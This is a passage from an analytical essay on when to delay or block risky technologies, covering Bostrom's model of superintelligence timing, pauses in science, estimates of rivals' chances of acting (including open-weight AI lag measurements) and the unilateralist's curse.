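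Such a rival needn't be reckless. A government that sees a 5 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war might use that figure instead of the 1 percent. By the same rule, it should then accept a launch risk of up to a third, so it would launch immediately.

### Bostrom's argument for short delays

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people alive now. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will eventually die too unless medicine improves radically.

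He takes the average person to have 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a chance x of killing everyone therefore gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 percent. The highest acceptable risk would fall to one third if success added only 20 years to the average life.

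The 97 percent figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can also wait for safety research, the highest acceptable risk is much lower. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is close to the rule in the worked example, but its background rate is the rate at which individuals die, 2.5 percent a year. With the same 20 percent launch risk and 10 percent rate of progress, it gives a delay of about three and a half months instead of 7.9 years. Nearly all of the difference comes from counting the ordinary deaths that occur during the delay.

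Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and research lowers it at only 1 percent a year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch at once, because people would die faster than the launch became safer. At 10 percent a year, the best delay is about nine and a half years. At 50 percent a year, it is less than five, because the research is soon done. The exception is that people should never attempt a launch that is almost certain to kill everyone and isn't getting any safer.

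Bostrom thinks progress in safety would actually be uneven. Researchers could test a finished system directly and use it to help with their work, so the fastest gains would probably come in the first months after it existed. In this version of the model, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

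He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, where there is less oversight. If companies keep improving chips and algorithms during a pause on AI systems, progress may be dangerously sudden once the pause ends. Enforcement might also require a system of control that stays in place after it is no longer needed.

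These dangers depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer hold back alone and use up its lead on safety work, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But such a pause can last only as long as the lead, and in early 2026 he put any developer's lead at a few months. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but it could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The people in charge at any given time may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and when those decades have passed, a new group may feel the same. This would repeat the chain of refusals, but here Bostrom regards the refusals as the mistake.

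### Arguments for waiting longer

Bostrom says that his analysis covers only existing people and doesn't by itself support any policy. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers may take literally. Haggstrom also objects that the calculation is about people's welfare and mostly ignores what they want. He is an existing person who cares about future generations, and the calculation leaves that preference out. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom similarly concedes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining time. Bostrom does test a version in which extra years matter less to people who already have many, and the best delays become somewhat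 longer.

Haggstrom's strongest point is about consent. A surgeon normally asks the patient before operating, but whoever launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should consent. Changing the numbers in Bostrom's model would not answer this objection, because it concerns who may take the risk, not its size.

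The conclusion also depends, as Bostrom accepts, on there being no other cure for ageing. He writes that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years, since most of them would live to see it.

Counting future generations as well can completely change the answer. Bostrom now says his paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that time, and lowering the chance of extinction by a little over one percentage point would make up for the loss. The deaths of people now living dominate the 2026 calculation but make almost no difference to this one. The background risk of extinction still matters, because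 a long delay is only worthwhile if humanity survives it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a much shorter delay. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to put off superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In their July announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and say that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. According to Axios' *First look*, they want development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, so that governments have time to prepare for job losses, concentrated power and loss of control over AI.

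In the worked example, a ten-year delay gives an 83.8 percent chance of survival, close to the best possible. By Bostrom's formula, ten years would be far too long if the launch risk started at 20 percent, but about right if it started at 50 percent. The AI Futures Project expects the present race to end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Someone who agrees could accept Bostrom's concern for existing people and still want to wait until about 2040.

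The delay would also mean giving up less than it seems, because people would still use AI short of superintelligence. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". Whether the two governments would agree to the delay and keep to it is a harder question. Kokotajlo admitted to Axios that the intended audience would probably not listen.

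### What a pause in science would cost

The harm from delay is easier to estimate for science as a whole, because its benefits have a long record. Clancy asks whether pausing all science for a year would be good if it meant that small groups became able to engineer deadly viruses a year later.

Clancy begins with a parent whose child will be born just as that dangerous time starts. Let d be the extra chance each year that a given person dies in an engineered pandemic. Without the pause, the child faces one more dangerous year, and if the child dies the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. But the grandchild gains the benefits of a year of science, which he puts at 0.125 percent of a lifetime's welfare from higher income and 0.261 percent from better health. The pause is worthwhile only if d is above half the sum of these benefits, or about 0.2 percent a year.

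His fuller models put the break-even point between 0.13 and 0.15 percent. The figures he derives from forecasts are much lower, at about 0.002 percent from superforecasters' estimates and 0.04 percent from subject experts' estimates. Even on the experts' figure, a year of science does considerably more good than harm.

These calculations leave out the chance that a pandemic ends civilisation. When Clancy includes it, the result depends on how much the future is worth. Under the experts' estimates, a pause is justified if the future beyond the period he can model is worth more than a threshold of 95 to 472 years of the present world's welfare, depending on how he models health. Under the superforecasters' estimates, the threshold is at least 19,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The tournament included only 14 biosecurity experts, so neither set of estimates is very reliable.

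Clancy also considers the possibility that a pause would come too late. The knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic may already be in published papers, and AI could make it easy to use even if science stopped. People would then lose a year of better medicine and higher incomes without becoming any safer. He compares the value of a dollar spent on science with that of a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. On the experts' forecasts, the dollar spent on science is worth 227 times as much if a pause now would be just in time to postpone the danger. It is worth 305 times as much if it is already too late, in which case no level of danger short of certain death would justify the pause.

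Before working out what a delay is worth, a first mover considering any block likewise has to ask whether the block would still delay anything. But the losses Clancy counts come from stopping all science, and a ban on one line of research would cause only a small part of them.

### Differential technology development

That is one reason to prefer differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. A first mover can do this by slowing the dangerous technology, putting more money into the protective one, or both.

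Suppose that extra funding in the worked example doubles the rate at which safety research lowers the launch risk, from 10 to 20 percent a year. A three-year delay then gives an 86.4 percent chance of survival. At the old rate, even the best delay, of nearly eight years, gave only 84.0 percent. A delay is worth more when people use the time better, and a first mover who can't hold off rivals for long may do better to spend on safety than to try for a longer block. The research can also help if the rival launches first, provided the first mover shares it. In the example, she needs the rival's risk in year three to be below 17.6 percent, regardless of whose research lowers it.

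Societies may already move in this direction as they get richer, as the planner does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Clancy notes that health's share of research spending has risen, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Both trends fit the model, though they could have other causes.

The approach works best where researchers can separate the useful work from the dangerous work, as Adamala and Glass try to do with small and large mirror molecules. It is harder where the protective research needs the dangerous technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that a technology's harms are easier to remedy while its scale is small, which favours keeping it small while remedies are developed. But if Bostrom is right that AI safety research will go fastest once the finished system exists, blocking the system would also postpone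 the most productive part of that research.

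## Estimating the chance that someone else will act

In the worked example of an AI launch, the choice between waiting for safety research and launching at once depended on how likely a rival was to launch first. People often answer such questions by going with a feeling that somebody is bound to do it, or that nobody would be so foolish. A first mover can make a better, though still rough, estimate by breaking the probability into parts and checking the result against similar cases.

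### A list and a yearly chance

The estimate starts with a list of everyone who could take the step this year and a list of those who may become able to later, with a rough date for each. Nobody could make mirror bacteria this year, so the first list is empty in that case. The second list is getting longer for advanced AI. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that most AI chips are in US data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. It adds that nobody knows how widely hardware can spread before it has spread too far, so it is unclear who belongs on the second list.

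The next step is to estimate each party's chance of acting in a given year, which is the chance that it will be able to act multiplied by the chance that it would choose to if it could. A laboratory with an 80 percent chance of being able to go ahead, and a 5 percent chance of choosing to if it is able, has a 4 percent chance of going ahead that year. Estimating the two factors separately helps because the evidence for them comes from different places, and people often have much more evidence for one than for the other.

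Suppose the list has five parties, each with an independent 5 percent chance of acting in a given year. The chance that all five refrain is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 percent, so the hazard is 22.6 percent. (Adding the five chances gives 25 percent, which is too high because it counts a year more than once if several parties act in it.) Over ten years, the chance that at least one acts is 92 percent.

Leaving a party off the list can matter more than an error in any of the five figures. If a sixth party, unknown to the first mover, has a 20 percent chance of acting, the true hazard is 38 percent.

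### Shared reasons

The figure of 22.6 percent depends on the assumption that each party's decision is independent of the others'. But laboratories in the same field read the same papers, apply to the same funders and worry about the same accidents, so if one has a good reason to refrain, the others may have it too.

Suppose a first mover thinks two cases are equally likely. In the first, all five parties share a decisive reason to refrain, so none will ever act. In the second, they have no such reason, and each has a 10 percent chance of acting each year. Each party's average chance of acting in the first year is still 5 percent. The chance that at least one party acts that year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, in the second case, and so 20.5 percent overall. This is close to the figure for independent parties, and a first mover who cares only about the coming year could ignore the difference.

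Over a longer period she can't ignore it. If the parties had no shared reason to refrain, the chance that none of the five would act in ten years would be 0.9⁵⁰, about half of 1 percent. Ten years without action therefore make a shared reason about 194 times as likely as no shared reason, and the chance that someone acts in the eleventh year falls to 0.2 percent.

| Quiet years so far | Hazard next year, independent parties | Hazard next year, possible shared reason |
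|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 22.6% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 0.2% |

The hazard for the independent parties never falls, because the first mover was certain of their chances from the start and so learns nothing from years in which nobody acts. The chance that somebody acts within ten years is 92 percent for them, but only 50 percent where there may be a shared reason. The same first-year estimate is therefore consistent with near-certain delay in the first case and an even chance of prevention in the second.

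The years in which nobody acted are so informative here because the two possibilities are far apart. Ten such years would hardly help to distinguish a hazard of zero from a hazard of 1 percent a year. They are also evidence only if the parties were able to act at the time. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium in the past ten years, but nobody could have, so this is almost no evidence of what laboratories will do once they can.

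A shared reason can also disappear for everyone at once. Maas, on Verfassungsblog, describes how nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Anyone who had looked up the law could have ended that restraint for the whole trade. In the example, if a cheaper method removed the five parties' shared reason in year eleven, the hazard would rise from 0.2 percent to 41 percent. A first mover who relies on other people's restraint should find out why those people are holding back.

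### How the first mover's own act changes the others' chances

She needs to estimate the chance that others will act after she has made her choice, and her choice may change that chance. If she abandons the project only after showing that it works, she removes the doubt that was holding others back. If that doubles each party's chance from 5 to 10 percent, the hazard rises from 22.6 to 41 percent. If she closes the laboratory, and one of the five parties takes on her staff and funding, raising its chance from 5 to 15 percent, the hazard rises to 31 percent. But if she explains her reasons and persuades each of the others to cut its chance to 3 percent, the hazard falls to 14 percent.

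Other people can copy a refusal as well as a success, and they can also misread it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) mentions an arrangement by the physicist Leo Szilard and others to keep nuclear research in the 1940s from helping Germany. Journals would credit scientists for their discoveries but withhold the details. This kept results from Germany, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the journals. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

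Proof that a bomb would work had a much larger effect, because nobody had to be persuaded any longer. The Soviet Union had a modest bomb project during the war, and two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a special committee with priority access to the country's resources.

### How often people discover the same thing

Some evidence comes from the history of science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that a discovery or invention becomes nearly inevitable once the knowledge it depends on exists. The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later examined 264 cases. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases, and ten or more years apart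 in about a third.

A list of repeated discoveries doesn't show how many discoveries were made only once. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to estimate this in 1979 from 579 repeated discoveries, of which 449 had two discoverers and 104 had three. These numbers closely fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many people each have a small, independent chance of success, with an average of about 0.8 discoverers per possible discovery. If the pattern also holds for the cases missing from the list, 45 percent of possible discoveries are never made, 36 percent are made once and 19 percent more than once. About 35 percent of the discoveries that are made would then have more than one discoverer.

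For a first mover who stays silent, 35 percent is probably too low, because scientists usually publish and others then stop looking. Merton thought that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made again by someone else if the first person hadn't published. Charles Darwin is a partial exception to the usual practice of publishing. He wrote a long essay on natural selection in 1844 but kept it private, and Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory and sent it to him in 1858.

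Computer security is a better test, because people who find a flaw in software sometimes keep it secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private stock of such flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of them within a year. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public reports of flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated 15 to 20 percent. At a constant rate, the first estimate implies that it takes about 17 years on average for someone else to find a flaw, and the second implies five to seven. Even within one field, the estimate depends heavily on which flaws researchers count and how many people are looking for them.

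Some technologies are easier than others to invent by a different route. Clancy suggests that many paths may lead inventors to the same small set of regularities in nature, and that inventors can survey the possibilities ahead much better than biological evolution can. A weapon that depends on one law of physics is therefore likely to occur to somebody else, while a product that depends on a long series of accidental choices about parts and standards may not.

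An idea can also go years without anyone acting on it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. Nobody was blocking penicillin. A valuable step can have a low hazard simply because the few people who could take it are busy with something else.

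### Forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons

During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said that ten, eleven or twelve nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. By the end of that year, five had tested a weapon. In March 1963, when four had done so, he warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. His lowest figure implied eleven new nuclear states, but by the end of 1975 there were probably three: China and India had tested devices, and Israel had probably built some.

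Kennedy's advisers were right that countries such as Sweden, Canada, West Germany and Japan could build a bomb. These countries had the scientists and the money, and some of them seriously considered it. But the advisers wrongly expected most countries able to build a bomb to want one. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments began or considered. Ten countries eventually built weapons, so about 70 percent of the programmes did not produce one.

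The governments that stopped had reasons in common. Many were protected by an American or Soviet security guarantee, and after 1968 the Non-Proliferation Treaty let each promise to refrain while its neighbours did the same. Kennedy had also said that the spread would happen unless his government prevented it. His forecast helped to bring about a treaty, so it may have been wrong partly because people believed it, which makes it hard to judge how good the original estimate was.

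The record is less reassuring when only one party needs to act. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, 19 months after the warning. The pessimists overestimated the number of new nuclear powers by a factor of about four, but they would have been right by then if they had predicted only that some country would join the four existing ones.

### The German bomb and the Soviet hydrogen bomb

In the two best-known cases where people feared that a particular rival would act, one rival was hardly trying and the other had already started. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb in 1939, including Rotblat, had good evidence that Germany could build one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin the previous winter, Werner Heisenberg was among the world's leading physicists, and Germany controlled the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. In 1940 it also captured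 a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which can be used in a reactor.

German records show that by early 1942 army officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they handed most of the research to civilians. According to the memoirs of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, when he asked Heisenberg that June what he needed, Heisenberg requested so little money that Speer lost interest. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that no German bomb was close. Heisenberg's group was still trying to get a reactor to run in the spring of 1945. Britain later held ten of the scientists in a country house and secretly recorded them. The transcripts, released in 1992, show that several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

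Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg held back for moral reasons, made mistakes or just thought the job too big, but the answer hardly affects an estimate of the hazard. The Allies had much evidence about German ability and almost none about German commitment, so they assumed the worst. A bomb needed vast factories, and the Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people at its peak. Signs of construction on that scale would have been better evidence than the reputations of German physicists, though they were hard to look for in wartime.

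The American debate over the hydrogen bomb began after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. That October a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the government against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and some members hoped that American restraint would encourage the Soviet Union to refrain too. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one with a design comparable to the American device.

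Soviet sources that became available decades later show that the Soviet Union was already pursuing a hydrogen bomb before the Americans debated whether to build one. Physicists in Moscow had proposed work on it in 1946, and in 1948 Andrei Sakharov thought of the design used in the 1953 test. The spy Klaus Fuchs had also passed on early American ideas. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American refusal to build the bomb as a trick or as stupidity, and would have continued in either case.

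The American decision may still have affected the timing. The Soviet government ordered faster work in February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in 1976 that the United States could have waited and still caught up soon after any Soviet test. On that view, the rival was likely to act, but waiting carried little danger. A fear of rivals can be accurate even when acting on it is unwise, and in both cases the people deciding knew little.

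### Past restraint

People who judge only from famous weapons will probably overestimate the chance that someone else will act, because the weapons governments built are better remembered than the ones they abandoned. To correct this, Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, declined or abandoned a technology, though he says many of them need much more analysis. The Americans, the British and the Soviets all gave up on radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

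But many of these technologies were expensive, difficult or useless. A general who cancels a nuclear-powered aircraft because it costs too much hasn't shown that he would cancel a cheap weapon that worked. Maas admits that this explains some cases. Others on his list look doubtful for the same reason. For example, he attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but early batteries also gave electric cars a short range.

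Maas replies that hindsight also misleads in the other direction, because once a government has dropped a project, people tend to assume that it would never have worked and that officials would have raced to build it otherwise. Some abandoned projects also left no public record, so the true number may be higher than 160. In a few cases, he finds that worries about danger, treaties or public opinion did decide whether a government dropped a project.

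A first mover could not calculate the chance that someone else will act from even a perfect list of cases in which people refrained, because the list leaves out how often people went ahead in similar circumstances. The nuclear programmes are unusual in that both numbers are known. Most of the other cases also involve only one or two countries. Japan's rulers, for example, restricted firearms for about 250 years while other countries kept improving them, which is no evidence that everyone would refrain.

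AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group had investigated by late 2023 and about a dozen more that are only plausible.

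The potential benefits were large in all three cases. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts estimates that artificially cooling the planet could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, some at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Drug companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test the first Covid vaccines, although doing so might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner.

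AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness, which is that it isn't clear who would have received the money. Most of the benefit of cooling the planet, for example, would go to people who hadn't paid for it. If a company could never have collected a gain, it showed little restraint by passing it up. AI Impacts expects companies to find it easier to profit from AI than from nuclear power or cooling the planet, so the three cases probably make restraint over AI look more likely than it is.

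They are more useful as evidence about how restraint spreads and ends. Scientific communities cross borders, so a taboo within one can influence laboratories in many countries at once. For a long time climate scientists avoided research on artificial cooling. Then the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold after two years. National rules are less closely connected, which is why France could build dozens of reactors while Italy banned them.

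Grace adds human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which scientists in many countries have almost entirely avoided without any formal agreement between governments. One scientist in China nevertheless edited the genes of embryos that became babies, and went to prison for it. This is a very low rate compared with most technologies, but the restraint would have failed if a single case had been enough to cause irreversible harm to everyone.

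It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Maas thinks that restraint has been easier where a technology took a long time to pay off, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution, or where the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI. In *No True Scotland* he defends including cases from premodern societies because, he argues, nobody has a good rule for leaving them out. A first mover estimating the chance that someone else will act next year should give more weight to cases with similar profits and rivals, though Maas's approach may be right for a historian asking what is possible.

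### Measuring a lead

A rival's intentions are hard to measure, but researchers can sometimes measure how far behind it is. For AI, the best measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer releases an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, that ability spreads from a few companies to almost anyone with enough computing power, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

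Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index to compare open-weight and closed models. For each day from January to late May, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025. The average would be six months if an open model counted as catching up only when its estimated score was strictly higher.

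The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI models carry out cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI found that safeguards were little obstacle, and estimated that one long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models.

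| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates agree well enough to rule out a lead of several years, but not to show whether the gap is now shrinking. They also depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with tests whose questions are secret, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The Decoder reports a joint British and American evaluation in which a newer open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but remained far behind the leading US models. AISI warns that its results can't predict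 whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Edwards and Emberson note that companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased, so the gap between published models may understate the true lead over open models. The lead over the nearest closed competitor may be much shorter, and a first mover also needs that figure to know how long she can safely wait.

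If she stopped and the open developers kept their present pace, they would reach her current level in roughly four to seven months. They might take longer if they had been learning from her, for example by training on her models' answers, or less time if her staff went to work for them. Her lead can be used to estimate when they will be able to act, but not whether they will want to. In the example of five independent parties, a six-month lead would cut the chance that somebody acts in the first year from 22.6 to 12 percent. After those six months, the chance would return to 22.6 percent a year, unless she had used the time to change what the others could or wanted to do.

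## Errors in the first mover's own judgment

A first mover can be wrong about the step as well as about her rivals. Anyone with the same evidence might make some of these errors. Others arise because the person who ends up acting for a whole group tends to hold the most extreme opinion in it.

### The most optimistic estimate

Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. Even if all twenty care equally about the world as a whole, the country with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone.

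In their model, V is the true value of a step, which nobody knows. Each of N actors makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so nobody is biased. Suppose that V is −1, so the step is harmful, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of them between −1 and +1. An actor wrongly goes ahead if her error is above +1, and the chance of this, p, is 15.9 percent. All N actors refrain with a chance of (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

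P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Even if all the actors are careful and well-meaning, the chance that at least one takes a step that each alone would probably have refused is 29 percent for two actors, 49.9 percent for four, 82 percent for ten and 97 percent for twenty. As a group grows, the highest of its members' independent estimates gets further above the truth, even though the average gets closer to it.

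Good steps are rarely missed. If V is +1, all four actors hold back only if each underestimates V by more than 1, and the probability of that is less than one in a thousand.

The result depends on the actors' errors being independent. If all four actors rely on the same mistaken paper, they make the same error, and the group is no more likely to go ahead than one actor alone. The actors also aren't competing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "unilateralist's curse" for a different effect, in which people who greatly fear a catastrophe and distrust their rivals have the strongest reason to race.

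### The most pessimistic estimate

Bostrom and colleagues show that the same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a good step. They illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. If V is +1 and each of four actors can block the step alone, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 49.9 percent.

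*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) finds both patterns in a model of how companies choose projects. A company that needs every manager's approval is more pessimistic than its managers, and one that needs only one manager's approval is more optimistic. In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) applies the point to censorship. A reviewer who suppresses a harmless essay that the other reviewers would have allowed acts alone, as does an author who publishes a harmful one against everyone's advice.

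Holding back and blocking differ most when the first mover's own judgment is wrong. Suppose a step is good, with V at +1, and five parties could take it. If the first mover wrongly holds back, one of the other four will almost certainly correct her mistake, but nobody can if she has imposed a block that binds everyone. If each of the five could impose such a block, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one would.

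The more effective a block is, the more it matters that the person who imposed it was right, because others can get around a weak one. A reader commenting on Davis's essay points out, for example, that when one country vetoes a United Nations resolution, other countries can often act without the UN.

A first mover should also ask how she came to be the one deciding. If chance gave her the power first, and she must either go ahead or block everyone permanently, neither form of the curse applies, and she is wrong 15.9 percent of the time in either direction. This does not hold if other people could have imposed the block before her and chose not to.

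Suppose the true values of such steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If her estimate is −1 and she knows nothing about anyone else's, she should expect the true value to be −0.5, since part of an extreme estimate is usually error. If she then learns that four equally well-informed people each judged the step good, she should raise her expectation to about +0.5. Blocking the step would probably be a mistake, even though her own evidence hasn't changed.

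### When people decide in turn

Each later decision-maker adds to N. If V is −1 and each relies only on her own estimate, each has a 15.9 percent chance of taking the step when her turn comes, and somebody eventually takes it. But later decision-makers can learn from earlier refusals.

Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's own study of it is right 75 percent of the time. The first person's study finds the step bad, so she refuses. The second refuses too if his study agrees. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and he follows his own study. After two refusals, a third person therefore knows that two studies found the step bad. Even if hers finds it good, the chance that it is good is only 25 percent, so she refuses whatever she finds. A fourth person learns nothing new from her refusal, so he and everyone after him refuse as well. *Counterbalancing Learning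 and Strategic Incentives in Allocation Markets* (2021) proves a similar result, in which the third person to receive an offer always declines.

In this example, the herd permanently prevents 56 percent of bad steps and 6 percent of good ones. If people had ignored each other, someone would eventually have taken every bad step. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) calls it a "pessimism trap" when a herd settles on the worse option. A hundred refusals would look like overwhelming agreement even though they rested on only two studies.

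The result changes if people publish their studies along with their refusals. The third person still refuses, but the fourth can now see that her study was favourable. If his own study is favourable too, the evidence is balanced and he goes ahead. In the long run someone takes each good step, but the share of bad steps that someone takes also rises, from 44 to 50 percent.

Transplant lists provide real-world evidence about such sequences. In the United States, officials offer a dead donor's kidney to one patient after another until somebody accepts it, so each patient knows that everyone earlier in the queue has refused. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied 9,384 of these decisions in Texas and found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality. Zhang then simulated 10,000 kidneys and compared patients' decisions with those they would have made if they had known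 each kidney's true quality.

| What patients learn about those before them | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9% | 7.9% | 88.2% |
| That they refused | 10.1% | 0.8% | 89.1% |
| What they privately knew about the kidney | 1.3% | 1.4% | 97.3% |

Sharing what people know is clearly best overall, but knowing only that others refused led to the fewest wrong acceptances, as in the example with the two studies. Wrong acceptance is the error that matters most when a step is irreversible and might be a catastrophe. This is only a weak argument for a long line of unexplained refusals, because people can misread a refusal they don't understand. When American physicists stopped publishing on fission, Flerov concluded that they were building a bomb.

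*Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (Doval, Echenique and colleagues, 2024) found similar herding among patients waiting for lungs. In its data, 47 percent of the lungs were refused by every patient on the list. In its simulations, hiding patients' places in the queue led them to accept more lungs, both good and bad, while sharing patients' private information led to the fastest decisions and the best results for those who received a lung.

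Both studies find that the strength of a refusal as evidence depends on who refused. A refusal by a patient who had the most to gain is strong evidence against an organ. But Zhang found that patients near the front of the queue could wait for an ideal kidney, so their refusals were weak evidence. For a dangerous technology, the most informative refusal would likewise come from a laboratory that had the skill and money to go ahead and would have profited from it.

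When two parties are competing, secrecy can instead make them more cautious. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2022), in *Negative results in science*, model two players who each want to invest first in a risky project. If their findings are private, a player who sees no move from her rival suspects that he found something bad and dropped out, so she looks for more evidence before investing. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that a planner who mainly wants to avoid bad investments may prefer the findings to stay private.

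### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When several well-meaning people can each take or block a step alone, each should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's overall bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest way to reduce errors in the first mover's judgment is to pool information. If people facing the same choice share their evidence and reasoning, they may come to agree, and their joint estimate will be better than any single one. But they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after long discussion. Sometimes the discussion itself is dangerous. For example, scientists who had accidentally made an airborne form of HIV could not safely consult the public about whether to publish the method.

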